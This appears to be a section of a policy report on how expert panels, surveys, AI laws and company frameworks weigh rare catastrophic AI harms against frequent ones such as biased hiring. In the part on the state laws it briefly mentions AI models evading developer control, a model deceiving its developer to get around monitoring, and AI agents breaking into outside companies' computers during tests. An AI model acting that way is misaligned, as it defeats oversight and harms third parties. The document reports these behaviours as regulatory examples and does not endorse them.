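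Psychologists have studied how much worse people consider extinction than a smaller catastrophe, though mostly among the public. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British and American participants to consider a version of Parfit's comparison between no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants thought extinction was the worst outcome, but only a minority agreed with Parfit that going from 80 percent dead to extinction was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead.

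More people agreed with Parfit if the question was about an animal species, if humanity died out because nobody could have children, or if the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences. Most agreed when extinction meant losing a very good future. Participants seem to have focused on the immediate deaths and suffering, which are similar in both catastrophes, unless something drew their attention to the future. In a small additional sample of people committed to reducing existential risk, most judged extinction uniquely bad even without such prompts.

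So people who work on existential risk probably differ from the public in how they value the future, as well as in the probabilities they assign. The result does not show whether the values or the work came first. People may choose to work on extinction risk because they already care about distant generations, or they may come to care about them by spending a lot of time thinking about them at work.

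### Who took part

The participants in these studies poorly represent the three professions that tend to use the three ranking methods. The tournament and the adversarial collaboration compared specialists with skilled forecasters, Field surveyed people who work on AI, and the podcast's host chose its guests. A chemical plant safety engineer or a sociologist who studies hiring would have been unusual in any of these groups, so the studies can't show whether engineers and social scientists rank hazards differently because of their training.

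Many of the worried participants also belonged to the same social circle. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, according to a reader who quoted the full report. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration also came largely through the effective altruism movement. Another reader noted that 51 percent of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extreme dangers.

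Recruiting like this can hide the effect of values. If everyone in a group gives future generations full weight, only their probability estimates can explain why some of them rank extinction higher than others do. A researcher who studied that group alone would find that values explain none of its internal disagreement, even if they are the main reason its members disagree with an economist outside the group. If values differ between groups, and the worried group cares more about the future, its greater fear of missing a danger may also raise its probability estimates, as work on inductive risk suggests.

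Response rates cause a similar problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 percent replied, and experts with strong opinions on AI safety may have been more willing to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an extreme case of self-selection, because it surveyed people who chose to attend a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70 percent chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severely disempower humanity. That is more than three times the concerned experts' final estimate, although the Harvard question covered more outcomes and assumed that nobody would slow AI down.

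## How can a panel measure the two kinds of disagreement separately?

A ranking alone can't show whether two people differ in their probabilities or in their values, and studies of experts on AI risk have focused mostly on probabilities. Researchers can measure both by asking each panel member for each probability and value judgment separately, then calculating the ranking that follows from the answers. They can then swap one answer at a time between members to see which swaps change the ranking.

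Saeri and colleagues partly separated the two kinds of disagreement by classifying their panel's disagreements. They regard disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk as largely empirical, because better evidence could settle it, and disagreement about who is responsible for addressing it as largely normative. But this is their interpretation of the answers. A single rating of responsibility covered who could act, who should act and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. An expert who rated cloud-computing companies as barely responsible might have thought either that they can't prevent misuse or that they have no duty to.

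### Asking for one ingredient at a time

Researchers first have to fix the hazard, the time horizon and the loss threshold. "An AI catastrophe" is too vague, but "a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI within five years and that kills more than 1 million people" would do. They also need to specify what governments and companies will do in the meantime. Saeri and colleagues described their scenario with safeguards in one sentence and left out specific figures, such as a share of GDP, because these might have influenced the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result. A specific description seems better for separating beliefs from values, because researchers can test the influence of a figure by varying it but can't recover what each expert imagined.

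Members should then rank the hazards directly, before they answer the detailed questions, so that they can't adjust the ranking to fit those answers.

Next, members give a probability for every level of loss, from no deaths to extinction. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a paper on how language models update probabilities, cites a 2010 study in which people were less overconfident in a narrow range when they had to assign a probability to every interval. For rare hazards, members need a finer unit than whole percentage points. Otherwise, someone who thinks the chance is 1 in a million will have to enter either zero or 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

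A panel can measure harm exchange rates by asking its members to trade off outcomes that are certain, so that neither beliefs nor risk attitudes affect the answers. For example, it can ask how many wrongful rejections by hiring software one program must prevent to be as good as another that prevents one death, if both programs are certain to work.

A question about future generations has to state how many future people to count, because how long humanity will last is a forecast, as in Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom. Researchers could ask members to suppose that extinction would kill 8 billion people and prevent another 992 billion from living, and then ask how many deaths in disasters from which humanity recovers would be equally bad. Someone who counts only living people will say 8 billion, and someone who counts everyone equally will say 1 trillion. Researchers can ask for each member's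 own forecast in a separate question.

To measure risk attitude, researchers give panel members gambles with stated probabilities. They might ask what chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people would be as bad as 100 certain deaths. A panel member who multiplies probability by deaths will say 10 percent. One who says about 5 percent gives the possible accident extra weight, but that answer fits both Buchak's theory with r(q) = q² and the formula f × N^a with a at about 1.3. Asking the same question about an accident that kills 10,000 people can distinguish the two, because Buchak's theory implies an answer of 0.5 percent and the formula implies about 0.26 percent.

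Members also answer Lohn's two questions about the strength of the evidence for and against the catastrophe. An analyst who doubts an expert's knowledge can increase the share assigned to ignorance. If an expert claims to be 20 percent certain of a catastrophe and 80 percent certain that none will happen, and the analyst considers her 30 percent reliable, the figures become 6 percent for a catastrophe, 24 percent against and 70 percent ignorance. Lohn's rule still gives a probability of 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 20 percent, so the hazard keeps its rank, but the panel can now see how little evidence supports it.

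Finally, researchers calculate each member's ranking and compare it with the one she gave directly. If the two rankings differ, the researchers can show her both and ask which answer she would change. She may have misjudged how the numbers combine, or she may care about something nobody asked about, such as whether the victims had agreed to take the risk.

### Swapping Anna's and Ben's answers

Suppose Anna and Ben agree that a frequent hazard, such as faulty medical software, kills 200 people a year. They disagree about a catastrophe in which AI kills everyone. Anna gives it a yearly probability of 1 in a million and counts the loss as equal to 1 trillion deaths, because she includes future people. Ben gives it a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million and counts only the 8 billion people now alive. He accepts Anna's forecast of how many people would otherwise be born but gives them no weight.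 Both rank the two hazards by expected loss.

| Probability | Values | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's | Ben's | 80 deaths |
| Anna's | Ben's | 8,000 deaths |
| Ben's | Anna's | 10,000 deaths |
| Anna's | Anna's | 1,000,000 deaths |

Ben ranks the catastrophe below the software, since 80 is less than 200. If he adopted either Anna's probability or her values, he would reverse that order.

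Anna's expected loss is 12,500 times Ben's. Her probability is 100 times his and her loss is 125 times his, and 100 × 125 = 12,500. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

log 12,500 = log 100 + log 125, or about 4.10 = 2.00 + 2.10.

On this scale, probabilities account for about 49 percent of the gap and values for 51 percent, whichever Ben changes first. With subtraction, the shares depend on the order. If Ben adopts Anna's probability first, his expected loss rises by 7,920 deaths, and adopting her values then adds 992,000, so values seem to explain 99 percent of the gap. If he adopts her values first, probability seems to explain 99 percent.

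Ben's ranking is much easier to reverse than Anna's, which the nearly even split doesn't show. Ben's two hazards would tie if his probability rose by a factor of 2.5, to 1 in 40 million, or if he gave full weight to 12 billion future people. Anna's expected loss would have to fall by a factor of 5,000 for hers to tie. She would still expect 10,000 deaths a year if she accepted Ben's probability, or 8,000 if she accepted his values. She would put the software first only if she accepted both. A panel should report which swaps reverse each member's ranking, because a reader who saw only the percentages might think that new evidence about AI could change Anna's priorities as easily as Ben's.

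### When the order of the swaps matters

The division is exact only when a score is a simple product. Suppose the AI hazard could also cause a smaller disaster that kills 10 million people. Anna and Ben both give this a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. That adds 100 expected deaths to each total, bringing Ben's to 180 and Anna's to 1,000,100.

If Ben adopts Anna's probabilities first, his total rises 45-fold, to 8,100, and her values then raise it another 123-fold. If he adopts her values first, they raise it 56-fold, and her probabilities then raise it another 99-fold. The effect of the probabilities is therefore a factor of 45 or 99, depending on the order. The order matters because the total is now a sum, and its logarithm does not split into one term for probabilities and another for values.

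Differences in risk attitude cause the same problem. In the single-catastrophe example, suppose Anna uses f × N^1.2 as her score, while Ben still uses expected deaths. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.2 multiplies the score by 96 if the loss is 8 billion deaths, but by 251 if it is a trillion. So the effect of risk attitude depends on whose values the researchers combine it with.

One remedy is to try every order and average the results on the logarithmic scale. In the example with two disasters, this gives a factor of about 67 for probabilities and 83 for values, which multiply to roughly the full gap of 5,556. Adding risk attitude as a third ingredient makes six orders possible, and averaging over them in the second example gives factors of 100 for probabilities, about 203 for values and about 155 for risk attitude. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide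 the gains from a joint project when each person's contribution depends on who has already joined.

The average always accounts for the whole gap, but it is partly a convention because it treats every order as equally relevant. It can also change if researchers split values into two ingredients, even though nobody has changed an answer. The range is often more informative. If probabilities account for a factor of 45 to 99, a reader can see that they matter a lot and that no exact share exists.

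### The discount-rate survey

Economists have tried a similar procedure on the social discount rate, which determines how much weight governments give to costs and benefits in the distant future. Nicholas Stern's review of climate policy used a rate of about 1.4 percent a year, while William Nordhaus used 4.5 percent. A million dollars of damage in a hundred years counts as about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $12,000 at Nordhaus's.

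Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, wanted to know where such differences come from. They contacted 627 scholars who had published on the subject and received 262 replies, 185 of which gave numbers. The survey was built around the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in which

discount rate = δ + η × g.

Here δ is the rate at which society should discount well-being just because it comes later, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and η describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. δ is a value judgment and g is a forecast. η is harder to classify because economists use it to express aversion to inequality and sometimes to risk. Experts gave a number for each of the three and, separately, the discount rate they would recommend.

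| Answer | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% |
| η | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| g | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2 to 5% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.27% | 0 to 10% |

Each expert also recommended a rate, which Drupp and colleagues compared with the rate calculated from that expert's own inputs to the formula. The two matched for only 36 experts. The calculated rates averaged 3.48 percent, more than a percentage point above the average recommended rate. Many experts commented that the formula left out things they cared about, such as uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of natural environments. An AI panel should expect similar mismatches and let its members explain them in comments.

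The results also show why researchers have to calculate the rate for each person. The median of the individually calculated rates was 3 percent. Combining the three medians instead gives 0.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.1 percent, which is so close to the median recommendation that the formula would appear to work well.

About 77 percent of the experts found a final rate of 2 percent acceptable, although they disagreed widely about δ. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023) found that philosophers also strongly supported 2 percent, but had different views on how ethics should enter the calculation. That study included only 29 philosophers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. It is still a useful warning that two people can agree on a ranking for different reasons and then disagree as soon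 as new evidence arrives.

The survey shows that busy experts will answer separate questions about forecasts and values. It neither asked them to rank hazards nor used gambles to measure their attitudes to risk.

### Combining the panel's answers

How a panel should combine answers also depends on which are beliefs and which are values. In *Positively Gamma Discounting*, Freeman and Groom (2014) reexamined a survey in which the economist Martin Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what interest rate to use for climate projects. The question was ambiguous, so some may have given an ethical opinion and others a forecast of market rates.

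Suppose one economist gives a discount rate of 1 percent and another gives 7 percent. If these are ethical opinions, Weitzman's method averages the weights that the two rates give to a future benefit. The combined rate is then 4 percent for a benefit next year but 1.7 percent for one in a hundred years, because the 7 percent rate gives the distant benefit almost no weight and the average depends almost entirely on the 1 percent rate. If the answers are forecasts, people's errors partly cancel out, and with enough independent forecasters the combined rate stays near 4 percent for distant benefits too. For Weitzman's full survey, Freeman and Groom found that treating the answers as ethical opinions rather than forecasts tripled the estimated cost of carbon emissions. They cautiously assumed that all 2,160 economists together knew only as much as 12 independent ones.

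Averaging the probabilities given by many members of an AI panel may bring the estimate closer to the truth, but averaging Anna's and Ben's values only produces a compromise that neither of them holds.

Even for beliefs, the members' answers are rarely independent. In one of Lohn's examples, one expert is 4.5 percent certain of a catastrophe and another is 6 percent certain, and each attributes 70 percent to ignorance. Their combined certainty is about 7.8 percent if they have separate evidence, but 5.2 percent if they are judging the same evidence. The second calculation suits a Delphi study better because the members read one another's reasons.

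### Errors in the answers

Answers about very small probabilities are the least reliable part of the procedure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat such probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once asked about them. A survey about extinction may therefore create some of the concern it records. Forecasters also have little chance to improve, because existential risk offers only "slow accuracy feedback" (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

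Switching from percentages to odds lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk about a million-fold. Experts may be less sensitive to the format, but a 2.5-fold change is enough to alter Ben's ranking. Comparisons with familiar events may help. Ben's answer of 1 in 100 million makes the catastrophe less likely than tossing 26 heads in a row, so researchers could ask him whether he really believes that.

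Any comparison or list of earlier experts' estimates can act as an anchor, a number that pulls answers towards itself. The best protection is to randomly assign members different formats and examples, then check whether their answers differ. Researchers can also ask the same person twice. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites studies in which the average of one person's two estimates was more accurate than a single estimate, and more accurate still when people assumed their first answer was wrong before giving the second. For tiny probabilities, it makes sense to average the logarithms. If a member first says 1 in a million and then 1 in 100 million, the second answer barely affects the ordinary average, which is about 1 in 2 million, while averaging the logarithms gives 1 in 10 million.

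Severity levels that treat unlike harms as equal can hide a value judgment. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and suggest a separate Delphi study to reach consensus on a scale for comparing such harms. A shared scale would make averages easier to interpret, but it is poorly suited to studying disagreement about values because it gives every panel member the same values from the start. It would be better to record deaths, money and damage to democracy separately, then apply each member's own weights.

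Many people who have never compared deaths with wrongful rejections will make up an exchange rate when asked, and may give a very different one if the examples change. Researchers can check for this by comparing a member's direct answer with the one her other answers imply. Suppose she says that one death is as bad as 1,000 wrongful rejections and that one rejection is as bad as losing $2,000. One death should then be as bad as losing $2 million. If she says $10 million when asked directly, the two values differ by a factor of five, and the researchers can ask her to reconsider all three answers. Her revised answers may be more thoughtful, but they will partly be a product of the interview.

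Fear of missing a danger can also raise a member's probability estimates, which could explain part of the 100-fold difference between Anna's and Ben's. To test for this, researchers could ask half the panel about values first and the other half about probabilities first. If the order changes the probability estimates, the two sets of answers are not fully separate. Even if the order makes no difference, members' values may have influenced their estimates long before the survey.

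These checks give each member a range of answers, and researchers should calculate the ranking at both ends. If Ben's probability varies from 1 in 200 million to 1 in 20 million depending on the wording, his expected loss varies from 40 to 400 deaths a year. His ranking of the catastrophe and the medical software then depends on the wording too. The same tenfold variation would not change Anna's ranking.

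## How do AI laws and company policies weigh rare and frequent harms?

California and New York laws on the most advanced AI models treat more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to more than $1 billion in property damage, though legislators probably did not intend to equate them. Other AI laws and company policies also give some harms more weight than others through the hazards they list, the thresholds they set and the dates when their duties begin.

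### The European Union's two tracks

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. A combination need not be a simple product, so any exponent above zero would fit in the formula f × N^a. An economist who multiplies probability by deaths and a Dutch safety engineer who squares the deaths could both accept the definition. It rules out only rankings that ignore severity, such as those based on incident counts.

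Legislators decided in advance which uses the EU AI Act treats as "high-risk", so officials rarely have to weigh rare harms against frequent ones themselves. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A failure in critical infrastructure could hurt thousands of people at once, but most of the other uses involve decisions about one person at a time. Ebers (2024) criticizes the Act for relying little on empirical evidence, for not weighing risks against benefits, and for its closed categories, though Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses. When it does, it must consider how many people such systems could affect and how much harm they have already caused, as shown for example by reports to the authorities, so incident counts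 can influence the list.

Under the Act, makers of high-risk systems will have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Judging the whole system means considering the combined effect of several hazards, which a risk matrix usually leaves out. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for "acceptable", and it would be hard to put a number on a violated right. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that the definition of risk suggests a calculation, while protecting fundamental rights calls for a more qualitative judgment.

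A second set of duties applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most capable models that could spread widely. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and a foreseeable harm qualifies even if it has never happened. These duties cover more than catastrophes, since the Commission's examples, which ASIS International quotes, include risks to fundamental rights as well as help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

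Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Under its fourth commitment, as summarized by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, assess the model against them and decide whether to go ahead. The criteria must include tiers based on what a model can do, and may also include estimates of probability. Two developers could therefore both follow the code even if one tolerates ten times as much risk as the other.

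The code is stricter about methods. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often requires appropriate measures to be at least state of the art, unless a developer can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does, but only for the choice of safety measures.

### Which EU duties came first

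The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A developer therefore had to start managing systemic risk 28 months before a hiring-software company has to meet the high-risk duties, and three years before a medical-device maker does.

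Legal 500 reports that legislators gave practical reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and countries had been slow to set up the authorities. This order therefore doesn't show that the EU thinks catastrophes matter more. The EU also banned several everyday practices first, in February 2025, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. Violating these bans can cost a company 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, compared with 3 percent for breaking the duties on systemic risk. Judged by fines alone, the most serious offenses under the Act are mostly harms to individuals.

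The delay still affects the people those systems judge. A hiring tool already on the market before December 2027 will generally stay outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Omnibus merely bought time. She argues that the demands on high-risk systems were excessive to begin with and that legislators should have fixed them, so applying them sooner wouldn't satisfy her.

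### Casualty thresholds in California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

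- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the act's original text, defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's SB 53. Earlier versions of both laws set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53. Lowering that threshold to 50 while keeping the damage threshold at $1 billion doubled the damage treated as equivalent to one casualty, from about $10 million to about $20 million.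 In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the figure was $100,000 per death at the same point on the scale. Legislators were probably choosing round numbers rather than pricing lives, but developers who follow the law have to apply the resulting thresholds.

Probability matters much less than severity in these definitions. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the laws don't specify whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is enough. Unlike Britain's safety regulator, they also don't set a maximum tolerable risk. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies.

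Most state AI laws have a different focus from the RAISE Act, which Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts with the many laws that deal with bias and discrimination. One such law is New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

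Local Law 144 doesn't require a minimum number of victims, and an employer may keep using the software whatever the ratio is. Like the RAISE Act, it mainly requires companies to produce information. Under Local Law 144 that information is a rate measured from past decisions or test data, whereas under the RAISE Act a frontier developer has to describe an event that may never have happened. California's laws contain a similar contrast. As CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) notes, the state already keeps an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems its agencies use, and a system can qualify for the inventory without threatening anyone's life.

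### Just below the threshold

Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier model could carry out two kinds of cyberattack on hospitals. The first has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 60 people, or 0.6 expected deaths. The second has a 50 percent chance of killing 45 people, or 22.5 expected deaths. Only the first exceeds the threshold, although the second is expected to kill almost 38 times as many people. Neither would have exceeded the earlier threshold of 100.

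The two limits also apply separately. An attack that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property falls below both, even though at $20 million per casualty it would be equivalent to $1.8 billion in damage. All the harm must also come from a single incident, so the harm from many small incidents can't be combined to reach either limit.

A simple threshold would rank the three invented hazards by their probability of causing more than 50 casualties, which gives an order that none of the three methods gave for these estimates. The chemical plant comes first, with a 1 percent chance each year, and the pandemic second, with a one-in-a-million chance. The medical software comes last because it kills two people at a time and never crosses the threshold. The rule gives extra weight to accidents that cross the threshold, but no more weight as they get larger, since 51 deaths and a billion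 deaths both count as one catastrophe.

The actual laws would probably leave out the chemical plant too. If an AI system misreads a sensor and causes a leak that kills 5,000 people, it hasn't helped build a weapon, committed anything resembling a crime or escaped anyone's control. The list of three behaviors can therefore matter more than the 50-person threshold. Legislators had some reason to keep the list narrow, because other laws already cover industrial accidents and a broad definition could involve frontier developers in every customer's safety problems.

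In practice the line is less sharp than these examples suggest, because nobody knows in advance exactly how many people an attack would kill. A developer who expects 45 deaths should see a fair chance of more than 50. A threshold is also easier to enforce than a duty to minimize expected harm, which would leave companies and courts arguing over every estimate. But the casualty threshold deserves occasional review. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law doesn't require it to review the casualty threshold.

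### What developers must report

The laws set a lower threshold for the number of victims in incident reporting. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. These incidents are precursors, much like the failures that nuclear regulators study.

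The definition still misses some useful warnings. An AI agent that breaks into an outside company's computers during a test, as several did in 2026, may not trigger a report if it injures nobody, causes less than $1 billion in damage and doesn't deceive its developer. Attempts stopped by an automatic safeguard would usually go unreported for the same reasons.

The EU definition of a "serious incident" is much broader than California's "critical safety incident". It includes one death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful rejection by hiring software could therefore count if it broke such an obligation. Frequent harms would dominate a list of the EU's serious incidents, whereas California's list would be short and contain only failures at a few companies.

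California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York will give them 72 hours. Both states require developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. The summaries will be anonymized and aggregated, and the individual reports are exempt from public records laws. Outside researchers therefore probably won't be able to trace how close an incident came to disaster, though state officials may.

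### Voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. The framework defines risk by combining an event's probability with the size of its consequences, and advises organizations to set priorities by impact, likelihood and available resources. Apart from considering resources, this is close to ranking risks by expected harm. NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, but advises stopping development and deployment if severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, until the organization can manage the danger. This advice would apply both to a hospital whose diagnostic system is severely harming patients and to a developer whose frontier model poses a catastrophic risk.

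AI companies' own policies set much higher thresholds than the state laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023 and since revised several times, gave very similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would fall below both companies' figures. If "thousands" means 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the companies treated one casualty as equivalent to about $100 million in damage, five times the amount in the state laws.

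Under one policy, OpenAI closely tracked only hazards whose harm was plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or irreversible. Biased hiring would not count as severe enough, and a slow loss of trust in emergency warnings would be hard to measure. OpenAI could still work on such harms under other policies, so their absence from this one doesn't show that the company ignored them.

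Both companies relied mainly on tests of what a model can do. OpenAI, for instance, rated a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI specified how large a loss counts as severe harm, but not how probable that loss must be to be unacceptable. Without that probability, an outsider can't tell how OpenAI would compare a likely attack that kills 2,000 people with an unlikely one that kills 2 million.

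### The texts compared

The last column gives the closest ranking method, though none of these texts ranks hazards explicitly.

| Text | Harm covered | Threshold | Role of probability | Evidence required | Closest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Mostly harm to individuals' health, safety and rights | A listed use; no minimum number of victims | Part of the definition of risk | Risk assessment, testing and monitoring in use | Incident counting, loosely |
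| EU systemic-risk rules and code (in force; code voluntary) | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Each company's own criteria | Foreseeable harm is enough; numbers are optional | Model evaluations and state-of-the-art safeguards | Catastrophe-averse, loosely |
| SB 53 (in force) and RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | A published framework and summaries of assessments | Catastrophe-averse at the threshold |
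| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since 2023) | Bias in hiring and promotion | None | Measured selection rates | Yearly independent audit | Incident counting |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Any harm from AI | Each organization's own tolerance | Combined with impact | Left to the organization | Expected value |
| OpenAI's policy, April 2025 version | Severe harm from a few capabilities | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Judged through capabilities | Tests of the model and its safeguards | Catastrophe-averse |
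| Anthropic's policy, 2023 version | Large-scale devastation caused by a model | Similar figures, given as examples | Judged through capabilities | Tests of the model | Catastrophe-averse |

Local Law 144 comes closest to incident counting because auditors measure how often an outcome occurs, though they don't rely on reports. The state laws and company policies exclude smaller harms, so they don't help decide whether those harms deserve more attention than a catastrophe.

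### Do separate tracks avoid the choice?

A legislature can address both biased hiring and an AI-assisted pandemic without deciding which matters more. It can require employers to audit their software and frontier developers to assess their models, and most of the cost falls on different companies. New York State charges large frontier developers for the office that will administer the RAISE Act, so that office doesn't have to take money from New York City's work on hiring. For writing rules, handling the two kinds of harm separately is a sensible answer to much of the dispute between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones.

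Enforcement is harder to divide between rare and frequent harms. New York's attorney general will bring cases under the RAISE Act with lawyers who could also work on discrimination or fraud. In the EU, national authorities will supervise many everyday uses, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Germany has given most of its national work to the Federal Network Agency, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). But the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. If a frontier developer sells a hiring tool based on its own model, the same office may have to check whether the tool is biased and whether the model could help someone develop dangerous pathogens.

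Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency could assign one more inspector to prevent either 2,000 wrongful rejections of job applicants a year or an expected five deaths a year from AI-assisted attacks. The better assignment depends on whether one death is worse than 400 wrongful rejections. The agency's managers may never state how many rejections they consider as bad as one death, and they may disagree about whether five deaths is a realistic estimate, but their staffing plan will depend on both judgments.

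Existing evidence can push that plan in either direction. An office that relies on complaints will hear mostly about harms that victims can see, such as scams and deepfakes, as the editors of an incident database do. Penalties can also distort priorities. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. Under Local Law 144, each failure to notify a candidate is a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1,500, so an employer that repeatedly failed to notify 2,000 candidates could owe about $3 million, as much as a frontier developer could owe for failing a second time to report a deadly loss of control.
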